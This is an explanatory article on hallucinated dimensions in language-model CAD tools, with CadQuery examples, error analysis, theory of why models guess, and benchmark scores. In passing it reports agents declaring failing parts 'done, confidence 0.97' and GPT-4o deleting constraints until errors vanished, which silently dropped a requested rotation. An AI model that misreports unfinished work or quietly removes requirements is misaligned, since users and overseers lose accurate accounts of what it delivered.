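# Hallucination and unverifiable output in language-model design tools

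## What do these tools produce, and what does it mean for a design to be wrong?

Computer-aided design (CAD) software lets an engineer define a physical part exactly enough to make it, with a size and position for every face, hole and edge. Text-to-CAD is the attempt to generate such a definition from ordinary language. Wong (2026), in *Is Text-to-Code a Precursor to Text-to-CAD?*, describes the goal as 3D geometry that comes from a prompt and stays parametric, so the user can still edit it by changing its numbers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now do much of this work, mostly by writing short programs that build the shape. Such a program can run and produce a bracket that looks right on screen but has a hole of the wrong diameter or a wall of the wrong thickness.

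### From a sentence to a piece of metal

Suppose someone types a request for an aluminium L-bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base, 50 mm tall and 8 mm thick, with two holes in the base for M5 bolts (bolts with a 5 mm thread). A language model might reply with this *CAD program*, code that builds a shape step by step when it runs:

```python
import cadquery as cq

base  = cq.Workplane("XY").box(60, 40, 8, centered=False)
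wall  = cq.Workplane("XY").box(60, 8, 50, centered=False)
holes = (cq.Workplane("XY")
         .pushPoints([(15, 24), (45, 24)])
         .circle(2.75).extrude(8))
bracket = base.union(wall).cut(holes)
```

The code makes two blocks and two cylinders of radius 2.75 mm, fuses the blocks, and subtracts the cylinders. It uses CadQuery, a library for the programming language Python. build123d and OpenSCAD do similar jobs. According to *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), CadQuery has become common in research mostly because language models write Python well.

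Python has no built-in representation of a cylinder, so CadQuery passes each command to a *geometry kernel*, the software that computes exact shapes from modelling commands and can measure them afterwards. CadQuery and build123d both use the open-source kernel Open CASCADE; commercial CAD packages use others, such as Parasolid. The kernel returns a *boundary representation*, or B-rep. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of faces, a set of edges and a set of vertices (corners), together with a record of which ones adjoin. The bracket has ten faces, eight flat and two cylindrical. The kernel stores each hole as a true cylinder with a radius and an axis, so a query for its diameter returns 5.5 mm. A query for the bracket's volume returns about 38,980 mm³. A B-rep is a *valid solid* when its faces close up consistently around a volume.

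The CAD system then exports the shape as a file. A STEP file keeps the exact faces. An STL file holds a *mesh*, a surface approximated by flat triangles, so a round hole becomes a polygon with many sides. It also records no unit of length, so 60 could mean millimetres or inches. For a milled part, manufacturing software computes a *toolpath*, the route the cutter will follow through the metal, and writes it as machine instructions, usually in a language called G-code. For a 3D print, a program called a slicer does the equivalent, layer by layer. The machine follows these instructions to make the part.

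*Design physical products with AI*, by the developer earthtojake, documents a free plug-in called text-to-cad that can now cover most of this. With it, an AI agent writes a build123d script, runs it to produce STEP or STL files, checks the part against manufacturing rules, slices it into G-code and sends the job to a desktop printer.

The program doesn't include the word "aluminium" from the request. The code describes only the shape, so the material has to be recorded separately, as a label in a richer file or a line on an order form. The code also contains several numbers that weren't in the request. The 5.5 mm diameter comes from workshop convention, since a bolt needs a hole slightly wider than itself. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026) included that conversion (M5 to 5.5 mm) in the instructions they gave their models. The hole positions,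 15 and 45 mm along the base, come only from the language model.

### The tools of late 2026

In many current tools, as in the example, a language model writes the program and a kernel runs it. The model may be a general one, used through a chatbot or a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and read the results), or a small specialized one, like the pair of 7-billion-parameter models that Yuan and colleagues trained. The program doesn't have to be in Python. Wong's article shows a garden-hose thread made by prompting a chatbot to write FeatureScript, the scripting language of the CAD system Onshape. De Curtò and colleagues gave their models less freedom. The models fill in a fixed form with a part type, dimensions and a list of holes, and ordinary code builds the shape from the form.

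Agents can also control a CAD application directly. In May 2026 Autodesk opened its CAD program Fusion to outside AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. *Introducing the Fusion MCP* (Krenisky, 2026) presents this as a way for AI to act inside the design environment instead of only advising on it. According to Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026), Claude can use the connection to create, modify and inspect sketches and solids in a live session.

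In *How to Improve Your Fusion Workflow with the Claude Desktop Connector* (June 2026), Autodesk recommends the connector for screenshots, reports and bulk edits, but writes that building geometry from prompts "isn't dependable enough yet for everyday use". It also lists brackets, mounting plates and simple enclosures among the things Claude can script, provided the geometry is well defined. Models have improved since June, but a vendor has little reason to understate what its own feature can do, so the caution carries some weight.

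Mesh generators are a different sort of tool. Microsoft's TRELLIS.2 takes a single image and produces a mesh with surface materials for rendering, according to Hugging Face's *TRELLIS.2 4B* page. Such generators grew up around graphics, but their makers now court people with 3D printers: in November 2026 the company Meshy.ai announced a printability benchmark for AI-generated models in *Same Prompt, More Complete Prints* (2026). A mesh can print perfectly well. What it lacks is the record of how the shape came about. As *Bridging CAD and Data-Driven Design* (2026) explains, meshes drop the parametric history, and getting from a mesh back to editable CAD operations remains difficult. To widen a bolt hole in the CadQuery program, the user changes one number. In a mesh there is no such number to change. (A few research systems generate B-reps directly, without a program; *Autoregressive B-Rep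 Shape Generation with Parametric Surfaces* (2026) includes a photograph of one such shape after casting in aluminium alloy.)

The term "CAD model" can mislead newcomers. *AI+CAD Data Representation Architecture* (2026) points out that ModelNet and ShapeNet, two well-known research datasets, are advertised as containing "CAD models" but contain no B-reps. ModelNet has meshes, and ShapeNet has meshes and point clouds.

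Until 2021, almost every learned generator of 3D shapes produced meshes, point clouds or voxels (small cubes). In *DeepCAD*, Wu, Xiao and Zheng (2021) instead treated a sequence of CAD operations like a sentence and trained a network on 178,238 models in that form. The network could reconstruct designs and produce random new ones, but users couldn't request a particular design. In *Text2CAD*, Khan, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used language models to write about 660,000 descriptions of the DeepCAD shapes, from "a long rectangular shape" up to instructions with coordinates. They then trained a network to turn text into sketch-and-extrude sequences, which repeatedly draw a flat outline and push it into a solid. Each coordinate could take only 256 values, which means steps of about 0.4 mm over a 100 mm sketch. General-purpose language models don't have this limit, because they write ordinary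 code that can contain any number. *TOOLCAD* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train open models as agents that call a CAD engine and use its feedback as they build.

### False numbers and invented ones

A *hallucination* is output that a model presents as correct but that is false or has no basis in the input. In mechanical design, hallucinations mostly involve geometry and dimensions.

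The bracket offers an example of each. If the program contains `circle(5.5)` instead of `circle(2.75)`, with the diameter in place of the radius, that dimension is false. The holes come out 11 mm wide, and the head of a standard M5 cap screw, which is 8.5 mm across, drops straight through. The hole positions are an example of the other kind, because the user never gave any, but the kernel cannot cut a hole without coordinates, so the program must contain some. Yuan and colleagues describe this case when they write that existing models "hallucinate dimensions" if the text is ambiguous. One of their examples is a prompt that omits the radius of an inner circle.

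A design tool can acceptably fill gaps in a request, as human designers routinely do. The guess becomes a hallucination when the tool presents it as if the request had specified it. Yuan and colleagues address this by having one model check for missing or conflicting dimensions and prompt the user to clarify them before another model writes any code.

### Four questions about one bracket

Asking whether the bracket is right bundles together four questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

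*Does the program run and give a valid solid?* The kernel can check this in a moment, but the bracket with 11 mm holes passes. De Curtò and colleagues warn that a script that parses without error can still give wrong dimensions or missing features. Even validity depends on the checker used. Their own software assembles an L-bracket by placing two boxes in one mesh. They don't mention a union to fuse the boxes, yet every mesh they exported counted as watertight.

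*Does the solid match the specification?* The *specification* is the set of requirements that someone has written down. This is checked by measuring the solid and comparing each value with the stated one, within a *tolerance*, the deviation that the designer permits. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) run 122 such checks on 13 small design tasks, including checks of overall size, volume, the number of cylindrical features and the position of each hole in a bolt circle. They focus mainly on the *silent failure*, a valid solid that the agent declares finished although it fails at least one requirement. A crash does much less harm because everybody notices it. They give the example of a part whose bolts sit on a circle of the wrong diameter, delivered with the message "done, confidence 0.97".

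Whether a part can be made depends as much on the production process as on its shape, because each process has *manufacturing rules*, such as a minimum wall thickness or corner radius. The program above gives the bracket a sharp inner corner where the wall meets the base. A milling machine can cut that corner from a solid block, but nobody can fold it from sheet metal as drawn, because a bend always has an inside radius. Rodrigues and colleagues leave manufacturability out of their current benchmark, so a part can pass every check in it and still be impossible to produce by the process the user intended.

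Whether the bracket does its job depends on what it has to hold up, which was not in the request. Engineers often estimate strength and stiffness with *finite element analysis*, a simulation that divides a part into small elements and computes stress and deflection under stated loads. They can't run this analysis on the bracket without specifying a load.

Whether a design meets its specification and whether it works in use are separate questions. A bracket can match every written dimension and still bend under a load its user never considered. The bracket with 11 mm holes fails its specification but might work for years with a pair of wide washers.

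### What a design can be checked against

*Ground truth* is an independent standard for judging an output right or wrong. Unlike an arithmetic problem, a design brief usually has only a partial ground truth, because a few sentences cannot specify every detail of a solid and, as Mallis and colleagues argue, many different shapes can satisfy the same prompt.

Researchers have nevertheless tended to grade these tools by how closely their output resembles a single reference shape. One common measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the volume two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together. Identical shapes score 1. Mallis and colleagues trace this practice to 3D reconstruction, where the input is a scan of an object and does determine the correct shape.

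IoU can score a bracket that doesn't work above one that fits the description. The bracket's 40 mm base could include the thickness of the wall, as in the program above, or the wall could stand outside the base and make the whole part 48 mm deep. Both are fair readings of the same words. If the 40 mm version is the reference, the 48 mm version has an IoU of 0.91 when the outer faces of the walls coincide and the holes line up. The version whose bolts fall through has an IoU of 0.97.

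Rodrigues and colleagues ran into this ambiguity. To test their *automatic grader*, the program that measures each part and decides whether it meets the requirements, they had a mechanical engineer from their own team judge 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The engineer's verdicts differed from the grader's on 14 parts, and ten of those came from one task, an L-bracket with a 60 × 40 mm footprint and an 8 mm wall. The grader used a depth of 40 mm, and the engineer used 48 mm. Rodrigues and colleagues defend 40 mm because standard practice is to dimension the legs of an angle bracket by their overall length. They are probably right about the practice, but their engineer still read the text differently, even for such a simple part.

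An alternative to resemblance is to test each stated requirement separately. Mallis and colleagues write every requirement as a short program that examines the B-rep and returns true or false, and a design passes only if all of its tests return true. The tests check only what the prompt specifies, so a test for two 5.5 mm holes through the base passes wherever the holes are. If the prompt is ambiguous, whoever writes the test still has to choose an interpretation, such as whether the bracket's depth should be 40 or 48.

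"Unverifiable" fits some properties of a design and not others. The kernel can count the bracket's holes, and it can measure their diameter and the bracket's width far more precisely than any workshop could cut them, so errors in these values can be checked if the request states them. The position of the holes can be checked once someone specifies it, and strength can be checked, within the assumptions of a simulation, once someone names an alloy, a load and a safety margin. If the request is for a "sturdy" bracket, a person has to judge whether the design qualifies. Other requirements are never written down because nobody thought of them, for instance that a spanner must fit between the bolt and the wall, and measuring the bracket won't reveal that such a requirement is missing.

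## Why does a language model produce geometry that looks right but is wrong?

A language model writes a CAD program before the geometry kernel computes any shape. While writing, the model has to track where each face lies, which way each axis points and how far each cut reaches, using only words and numbers. It can get any of these wrong without breaking a rule of the programming language.

### A through hole that doesn't go through

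Suppose someone asks for a plate 80 × 50 mm and 8 mm thick, with two through holes for M5 bolts, 60 mm apart. A language model could plausibly reply with this:

```python
import cadquery as cq

plate = cq.Workplane("XY").box(80, 50, 8)
drill = (cq.Workplane("XY", origin=(0, 0, -1))
         .pushPoints([(-30, 0), (30, 0)])
         .circle(2.75).extrude(10))
plate = plate.cut(drill)
```

The program makes a plate and subtracts two cylinders from it, but the holes are only 5 mm deep and leave a 3 mm floor. The cylinders run from −1 to 9 mm in height, which would cut through a plate that ran from 0 to 8 mm. Overshooting the plate by a millimetre on each side is sensible practice because it leaves no thin skin behind. But CadQuery's `box` command centres the plate on the origin by default, so it runs from −4 to 4 mm, and the cylinders remove metal only between −1 and 4 mm.

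Every command in this program is legal. A cylinder may stick out of the block, and engineers often want a hole with a floor (a blind hole). The request includes the word "through", but nothing in the program corresponds to it, so the program runs without an error. The kernel returns a valid solid that measures 80 × 50 × 8 mm and has two 5.5 mm cylindrical faces in the right places. In the slanted view from above that CAD programs often show, the rims of the holes hide the floors, so the part looks just like the correct one. The two parts have an IoU of 0.996. To find the error, someone has to measure the depth of the holes, look straight down them or turn the part over. The L-bracket program shown earlier avoided the problem because it contained `centered=False`.

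A model can confuse faces as easily as heights. CadQuery selects faces with short expressions, such as `faces(">Z")` for the one furthest up. On the plate this is the top surface, but on the L-bracket it is the narrow top of the wall, 50 mm up, rather than the upper side of the base, where the bolts go. A 5.5 mm hole centred on that face would run down inside the 8 mm wall with 1.25 mm of metal on either side, and the kernel would accept it.

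Several papers report such errors. *LLM4CAD-Editor* (2026) describes an instruction to form a conical top on a block by revolving a triangle around the central vertical axis. The instruction didn't say where to draw the triangle, and the model's program drew it on a new vertical plane instead of attaching it to a face of the block, which left the cone floating. *BenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn pictures of parts into programs, includes an output that has several fine details right but is extruded from the wrong plane. Its IoU is substantially higher when the comparison allows 24 orientations, which suggests that the shape was roughly right and the orientation wrong. In *Iterative Diagnosis-Driven Augmented Generation (IDDAG) for Programmatic 3D CAD*, Paviot, Fortineau and Lamouri (2025) had Claude Haiku generate an aircraft wing. On its first attempt, the model failed to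 produce the curves. On its second, it drew the cross-section correctly but extruded it in the wrong direction.

### Handing the arithmetic to a solver

If these errors come from tracking coordinates in text, a tool that takes over the tracking should reduce them. *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design language, AIDL, that takes this approach. In AIDL, a program can specify how pieces relate, for instance that two points coincide or that two arcs have the same diameter. A constraint solver then finds coordinates that satisfy all the specified relations.

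AIDL's main example is a telephone handset. One arc starts at `handset.base.top_left`, which names a corner of a rectangle. The model therefore doesn't have to recompute the corner's position, and the arc stays attached if the rectangle changes. Another arc is placed with explicit coordinates and doesn't quite meet the rectangle, so a "coincident" constraint closes the gap. AIDL also groups shapes into a hierarchy, such as a telephone's base, receiver and dial. The solver works from the smallest groups upward. If a relation between two groups doesn't hold, the solver tries moving whole groups before it changes the dimensions inside them.

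Jones and colleagues tested AIDL with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each of 36 prompts ten times in AIDL, in two reduced versions of it, and in OpenSCAD. For AIDL, the model received a description of the language and six sample programs. If a program failed, the model received the error message and tried again, stopping after five failed attempts. CLIP, a neural network that rates how well a picture matches a text, scored the valid results.

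| Language | Runs that gave a valid program | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| AIDL | 64% | 28.90 |
| AIDL without constraints | 94% | 28.89 |
| AIDL without hierarchy | 77% | 28.64 |
| OpenSCAD | 79% | 27.32 |

Removing the constraints left the CLIP score almost unchanged, but the programs without constraints often produced detached parts. Jones and colleagues point out that CLIP gives little weight to whether pieces connect precisely, so their evidence for the solver is mostly visual. In one example, they asked the model to raise the light of a lighthouse. In AIDL, the lighthouse grew taller and stayed whole, while in OpenSCAD the light moved up and came loose from the tower. These results are consistent with the idea that coordinate tracking causes errors, but the experiment did not measure dimensions, so it does not show how many errors the solver removed.

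The constraints also reduced the share of valid programs from 94% to 64%, probably because stated relations can conflict or refer to things that don't exist, while a list of coordinates nearly always draws something. AIDL seems to have replaced some errors that are easy to miss with obvious failures, which is better for anyone who plans to manufacture the part.

AIDL is also limited to two dimensions, so errors in hole depth cannot arise. The study with human viewers had 32 responses, about eight per language, and a bug removed some lines from the pictures. GPT-4o is also old now. When Jones and colleagues tried it on FeatureScript, Onshape's scripting language, it almost never produced a program with correct syntax, whereas by 2026 a chatbot could write the garden-hose thread mentioned earlier. Stronger models may need a solver less. A solver enforces only the relations in the program, so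 if the model leaves out the condition that a hole must reach the bottom face, the hole can still stop at 5 mm.

Newer work still separates geometry from code. *CADForge* (2026), a system that reconstructs a CAD model from a single picture, resolves the main geometric relations before a language model writes the CadQuery program. Its developers say this gives more stable code and more faithful shapes. When a later review finds a fault, the system traces it to either the geometry or the code and repeats that step.

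A program's notation matters even without a solver. *CADFS*, a dataset of about 450,000 designs written as FeatureScript programs, reports that invalid outputs from the trained model fell from 24% to 10% when its developers defined each line by two endpoints instead of a starting point and a direction. The typical distance between the generated and reference surfaces hardly changed, so in this case the simpler notation mainly prevented obvious failures.

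### Commands that don't exist and commands that do something else

The AIDL experiment also shows how a visible error can become a hidden one. A rectangle in AIDL can rotate only through a constraint, usually one called `Angle`. GPT-4o often marked rectangles as rotatable, but when it tried to rotate one, it wrote a constraint called `Rotate`, which AIDL doesn't have, and the program stopped with an error message. The model most often responded to such messages by deleting constraints or whole structures until the error went away, which also removed the rotation. Every rectangle in the generated examples ended up parallel to the axes. Someone who saw only the final program couldn't tell that the model had tried to rotate anything.

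Invented commands usually cause a visible error. Paviot and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a program to make an M10 nut with pythonocc, a Python interface to the Open CASCADE kernel. The reply used a class called `BRepBuilderAPI_MakePrism`, which does not exist (the real one is `BRepPrimAPI_MakePrism`), so Python reported an error. The researchers then wrote a smaller library with plainer names and put its documentation in the prompt, and the model produced a working nut. Documentation helped less with the content of a design. Their first ball bearing, made with the same approach, was a simplified cylinder with nothing inside, and they needed four rounds of feedback to get a complete bearing with proper races and ball spacing.

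Misusing a real command is more dangerous, because the program may still run. CadQuery's `hole` takes a diameter, while `circle` takes a radius, so a model that writes `hole(2.75)` for an M5 bolt gets a 2.75 mm hole and no error. *ExpConCAD* (2026) attributes both syntax errors and such misuse to the models' weak understanding of CadQuery. The misplaced cylinders in the plate program are another example, because the model did not account for `box` centring its shape by default.

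A fillet rounds off an edge. The kernel reports an error if the fillet's radius is too large for the surrounding faces, but it accepts a fillet of acceptable size on the wrong edge. The model trained on *CADFS* sometimes put fillets on the wrong edge and sometimes left them out.

Many repair methods start from an error message, so they help mainly with failures that produce one. *CADSmith* (2026) has a database of 25 common CadQuery and Open CASCADE failures, among them oversized fillets, outlines that don't close and misused selectors. When a program crashes, the system matches words in the error message to entries in the database and retrieves instructions for a fix. A selector that picks the wrong face without causing a crash never triggers this search. In *ExpConCAD*, the repair stage may correct syntax and the use of commands, but not the modelling logic or the numbers. This restriction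 prevents the model from deleting half the design to get rid of an error, as GPT-4o did with AIDL, but it also means that the repair stage can't correct a wrong number in the first draft.

### Numbers the request didn't give

Better geometry won't help with a dimension that nobody supplied. The program has to contain some number, as with the bracket's hole positions. According to Yuan and colleagues, most text-to-CadQuery systems treat the user's prompt as a fixed specification and make corrections only after something has failed, so the model fills in a typical value. This rarely matters for the corner radius of a cover, but it matters a lot for bought-in components because their dimensions are already fixed.

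A 6203 ball bearing, the type Paviot and colleagues used, has a 17 mm bore, a 40 mm outer diameter and a 12 mm width regardless of manufacturer. These dimensions appear in many catalogues, so a current model will probably recall them. But the mounting hole positions for a small display board may appear in only one datasheet, and boards that look alike can have different hole spacings. The model can still produce a plausible spacing, and the code looks the same whether the number was recalled or guessed.

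Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, give a statistical reason for such guesses. They consider all plausible outputs and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Now imagine a simpler task than writing: to decide whether a given output is valid, when half the examples are valid text from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task. It counts an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

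error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Birthdays illustrate the inequality. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. No pattern connects a name to a date, so if a birthday is missing from the training data, the model can hardly do better than chance at telling the correct date from a wrong one. The misclassification rate is then close to one half, so the error rate must be close to one. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of the text it learned from. The same analysis applies to rare facts. If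 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The hole spacing of an obscure display board is the same type of arbitrary fact.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 20% confident in a spacing of 23.5 mm. Stating it earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer lost one point, the guess would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining would be better. Under the usual scoring, a model that always guesses when unsure beats an otherwise identical model that reports its uncertainty, so developers who optimise for the benchmark end up with a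 model that guesses.

Their examples are factual questions, so extending the argument to CAD is an inference, though it seems a fair one. When a benchmark compares each output with a reference shape, a model gets no credit for asking a sensible question about a missing dimension. Intersection over union (IoU) even gives partial credit for near misses, so guessing a typical value is likely to earn some credit.

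Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures a "hallucination rate" in its test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

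The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42% and amounts to less than 5% of the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with its 50% hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, so it gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also many more wrong ones.

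The wide range among leading models suggests that the tendency to guess depends heavily on how developers train them, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. Newer releases don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, but the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher again. None of these rates measures how often a model invents a hole spacing, because the test uses factual questions rather than design tasks.

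*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for hallucination. One is a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, but this does little to explain errors in a part such as a mounting plate. The other is that training on human ratings rewards agreement, because people prefer answers that agree with them. Such training could make a model accept a mistaken dimension in a brief without comment, although Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced hallucinations.

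### What CAD files leave out

A model may also choose a bad dimension because its training data never showed what the dimension was for. Machine Design's *Why Text-to-Geometry AI Keeps Failing on Simple Parts* makes this argument with a lock washer, a split and slightly twisted ring that sits under a nut. Its author, Maor Farid, is co-founder and CEO of Leo AI, which sells AI for mechanical engineering. He explains that the split makes the ring a spring, that the height of the unloaded ring determines how hard it pushes back, and that the cut ends bite into the surfaces around them. If that height changes by a few tenths of a millimetre, the washer looks the same but doesn't do its job. The wrong heat treatment can also make the washer fail without changing its shape.

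Farid argues that a CAD file records the height of the ring but not that it matters more than a dimension somebody picked by eye. He contrasts the washer with a bracket, where most dimensions can be slightly off without harm. He also says that every text-to-geometry system on the market fails on the washer, but he reports no tests, and this claim is harder to check than the one about files. One of his remedies, training on physics and engineering standards, suits a company in his line of business.

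The fit between a bearing and its housing is a good example. A 6203 bearing needs a hole of about 40 mm, slightly smaller than the bearing if friction should hold it in place and slightly larger if it should slide in by hand. The difference is a few hundredths of a millimetre. Designers normally model the hole at exactly 40 mm in both cases and state the fit on a drawing, so the two holes are identical in the training data of a model trained only on the solids.

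The text that accompanies the shapes in research datasets doesn't fill this gap. *CADFS* used one language model to translate each CAD program into an English description and another to review the result. *Text2CAD* produced its descriptions in a similar way. A description made this way can include an 8 mm thickness, but not the load that made 8 mm necessary, unless the model guesses.

This problem affects specialised models more than general ones. A general-purpose model has also been trained on textbooks, standards and workshop forums, and it can often explain what a lock washer does. But it still has to connect that explanation to a number in a program, and few of its training examples contain both. Farid suggests asking a tool to design a lock washer for a specific bolt, then asking it to explain the height. A good answer includes a reason and a source, though he warns that the tool may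 also make up the reason.

### Parts without a real size

Some datasets don't preserve the size of a part. Neural networks learn more easily from numbers in a uniform range, so researchers often rescale every design to a standard size. Dividing the L-bracket's dimensions by its longest side, 60 mm, gives a wall thickness of 0.133 and a hole diameter of 0.092. A bracket ten times as large, with an 80 mm wall and 55 mm holes, gives the same numbers. A model trained on them can learn the usual proportions of a bracket, but not that an M5 bolt needs a 5.5 mm hole or that a wall can be too thin to print, because those facts depend on the part's actual size.

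DeepCAD, the dataset behind much of this research, defines each sketch in a standardised frame and then scales and moves it. According to *CADFS*, earlier systems that generate CAD code inherited these coordinates and so can't produce parts at their real size. The programs and descriptions in *CADFS* keep each design's original dimensions.

One experiment suggests how much accuracy a model loses when its training text and code use different coordinates. The developers trained one model on their descriptions paired with their FeatureScript programs, and another on the same descriptions paired with Python programs derived from DeepCAD. They measured error by Chamfer distance, an average squared distance between the generated and reference surfaces, relative to the size of the part. The median was 0.06 with FeatureScript and 1.93 with Python. They attribute the gap to the mismatch between the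 descriptions and the Python code, citing the standardised sketches as an example. The two kinds of program also differ in other ways, so lost scale may explain only part of the gap.

General-purpose models should have less of this problem, because ordinary code and text contain real dimensions. But they have the same difficulty with pictures, since a photograph showing only a bracket doesn't show whether it is 60 or 600 mm wide. In *CADFS*, when the model received the coordinates of a box around the part along with the images, the median Chamfer distance fell from 0.58 to 0.14 and invalid outputs from 14% to 9%. The box also gives the part's proportions and position, which probably explains some of the improvement.

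## How often are the designs wrong, and how does the measure change the answer?

These tools have no single error rate because researchers count different things as correct. In 2026 the best system scored 61% on one benchmark and 84% on another. On a third, agents produced a valid file for a right-angle gearbox in 97% of attempts, but they averaged 4% when the grader also tested whether the gearbox worked.

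### One hole in the wrong place

A language model might design a 100 × 60 mm plate, 8 mm thick, with four 6.6 mm through holes for M6 bolts. If it places three holes correctly but puts the fourth far from its intended position, the plate won't bolt on.

Without holes, the plate has a volume of 48,000 mm³. Each hole removes π × 3.3² × 8 ≈ 273.7 mm³. The faulty plate and the correct one share all the material outside five holes: the three good ones, the one that should be there and the stray one. Together they cover everything except the three good holes. So

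IoU = (48,000 − 5 × 273.7) / (48,000 − 3 × 273.7) ≈ 0.988

Other mistakes on the same plate give these values:

| Plate | IoU with the correct plate | Takes all four bolts? |
|---|---|---|
| One hole missing | 0.9942 | No |
| One hole in the wrong place | 0.9884 | No |
| 0.1 mm too thin | 0.9875 | Yes |
| No holes at all | 0.9772 | No |

The plate that is a tenth of a millimetre too thin would be usable for almost anyone, yet it scores lower than the one with the stray hole. A strict threshold doesn't solve this either, because the effect of a hole on the score depends on the size of the part. On a 30 × 20 mm plate, the same mistake would lower the IoU to 0.86.

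The stray hole also has little effect on Chamfer distance, which averages the squared distance from points on each surface to the nearest point on the other. The hole's wall is about 1% of the plate's surface, and every point on it lies within 4 mm of the top or bottom face of the correct plate. The average comes to about 0.07 mm², as if the whole surface were off by a quarter of a millimetre. Some researchers also report the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between the surfaces. Here it is 4 mm, which stands out. But rounding one corner of the correct plate to a 10 mm radius gives about the same figure, even though the plate still bolts on.

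The share of programs that run and produce a valid solid is the easiest figure to collect, and by that measure all four plates in the table are successes. A check against a list of named dimensions catches the misplaced hole if the list includes the hole's position, but not if it gives only the number of holes and their diameter. A functional test that pushes four virtual bolts through the plate could catch the mistake without a list of dimensions, but somebody has to write a test for each type of part, and each test covers only the functions its writer thought of.

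### Scores for resemblance

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *BenchCAD*, from researchers at the University of Virginia, the University of California, San Diego, and Rice University. Its first version contains 17,900 CadQuery programs in 106 families of parts, such as springs, gears and flanges. Experts wrote a generator for each family, and about half the families take their dimensions from published standards. Models write a program from four views of a part, edit an existing program, or answer questions about a part from its pictures or its code. The main score for a written program is IoU, measured on a grid of small cubes. According to the project page, no language model acts as a judge.

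In May 2026 the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 0.318 for writing programs from pictures, on a score that combines IoU with other measures. The outlines were roughly right, but a developer wrote in a post about *BenchCAD* that inside the parts "threads vanish, fillets disappear, draft angles round to zero". (A draft angle is the slight taper that lets a moulded part leave its mould.) One test part was a coil spring whose standard requires closed, flat ends so that it sits squarely on a surface. The model wrote a helix with the same pitch throughout and the wrong cross-section.

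A model can earn some of the marks on such tests without seeing the part. On questions about pictures, the best model scored 0.587, but the researchers still measured 0.375 with blank images. Familiarity also affects the score. A small model, with 2 billion parameters, trained on all but ten of the families scored 0.75 on the families it had seen and 0.46 on the other ten.

For editing tasks, *BenchCAD* has a good answer to the problem of the stray hole. If the instruction is to move that hole to its proper place, a model that changes nothing already has an IoU of 0.988. The researchers therefore score only how much of the remaining gap an edit closes:

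score = (IoU after − IoU before) / (1 − IoU before)

A model that changes nothing now scores 0. One that fills in the stray hole but forgets to drill the new one gets 0.5, which still seems generous for a plate with three holes. The best model in May averaged 0.865 on these edits. In the program-writing task, a part of the wrong size can still score well because the benchmark's scoring allows for differences in rotation and scale.

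Scores on the first version rose quickly. By 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 84.3% on writing programs from pictures when it could use tools to check its work, according to AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026). Two weeks later, the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo published Stevenson's *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (2026).

The BenchCAD team released version 2.0 in October. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) reports that this version adds engineering drawings and assemblies and tests agents that work with tools in an offline environment. Version 2.1 followed, with a core test of 100 cases in six tasks, one of which is wiring circuit boards. Fable 5.1 had not changed, but it scored only 0.444 on this much harder test.

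Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 0.835, Stevenson reported in November in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (2026). EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) gives the same figure. Both models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's own *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. On BenchCAD's standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 0.754. Stevenson attributes the rise partly to the model's ability to inspect and revise its work. Tool access can't fully explain the rise, though, because Fable 5.1 had the same configuration and scored about half as much.

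### Scores for named dimensions

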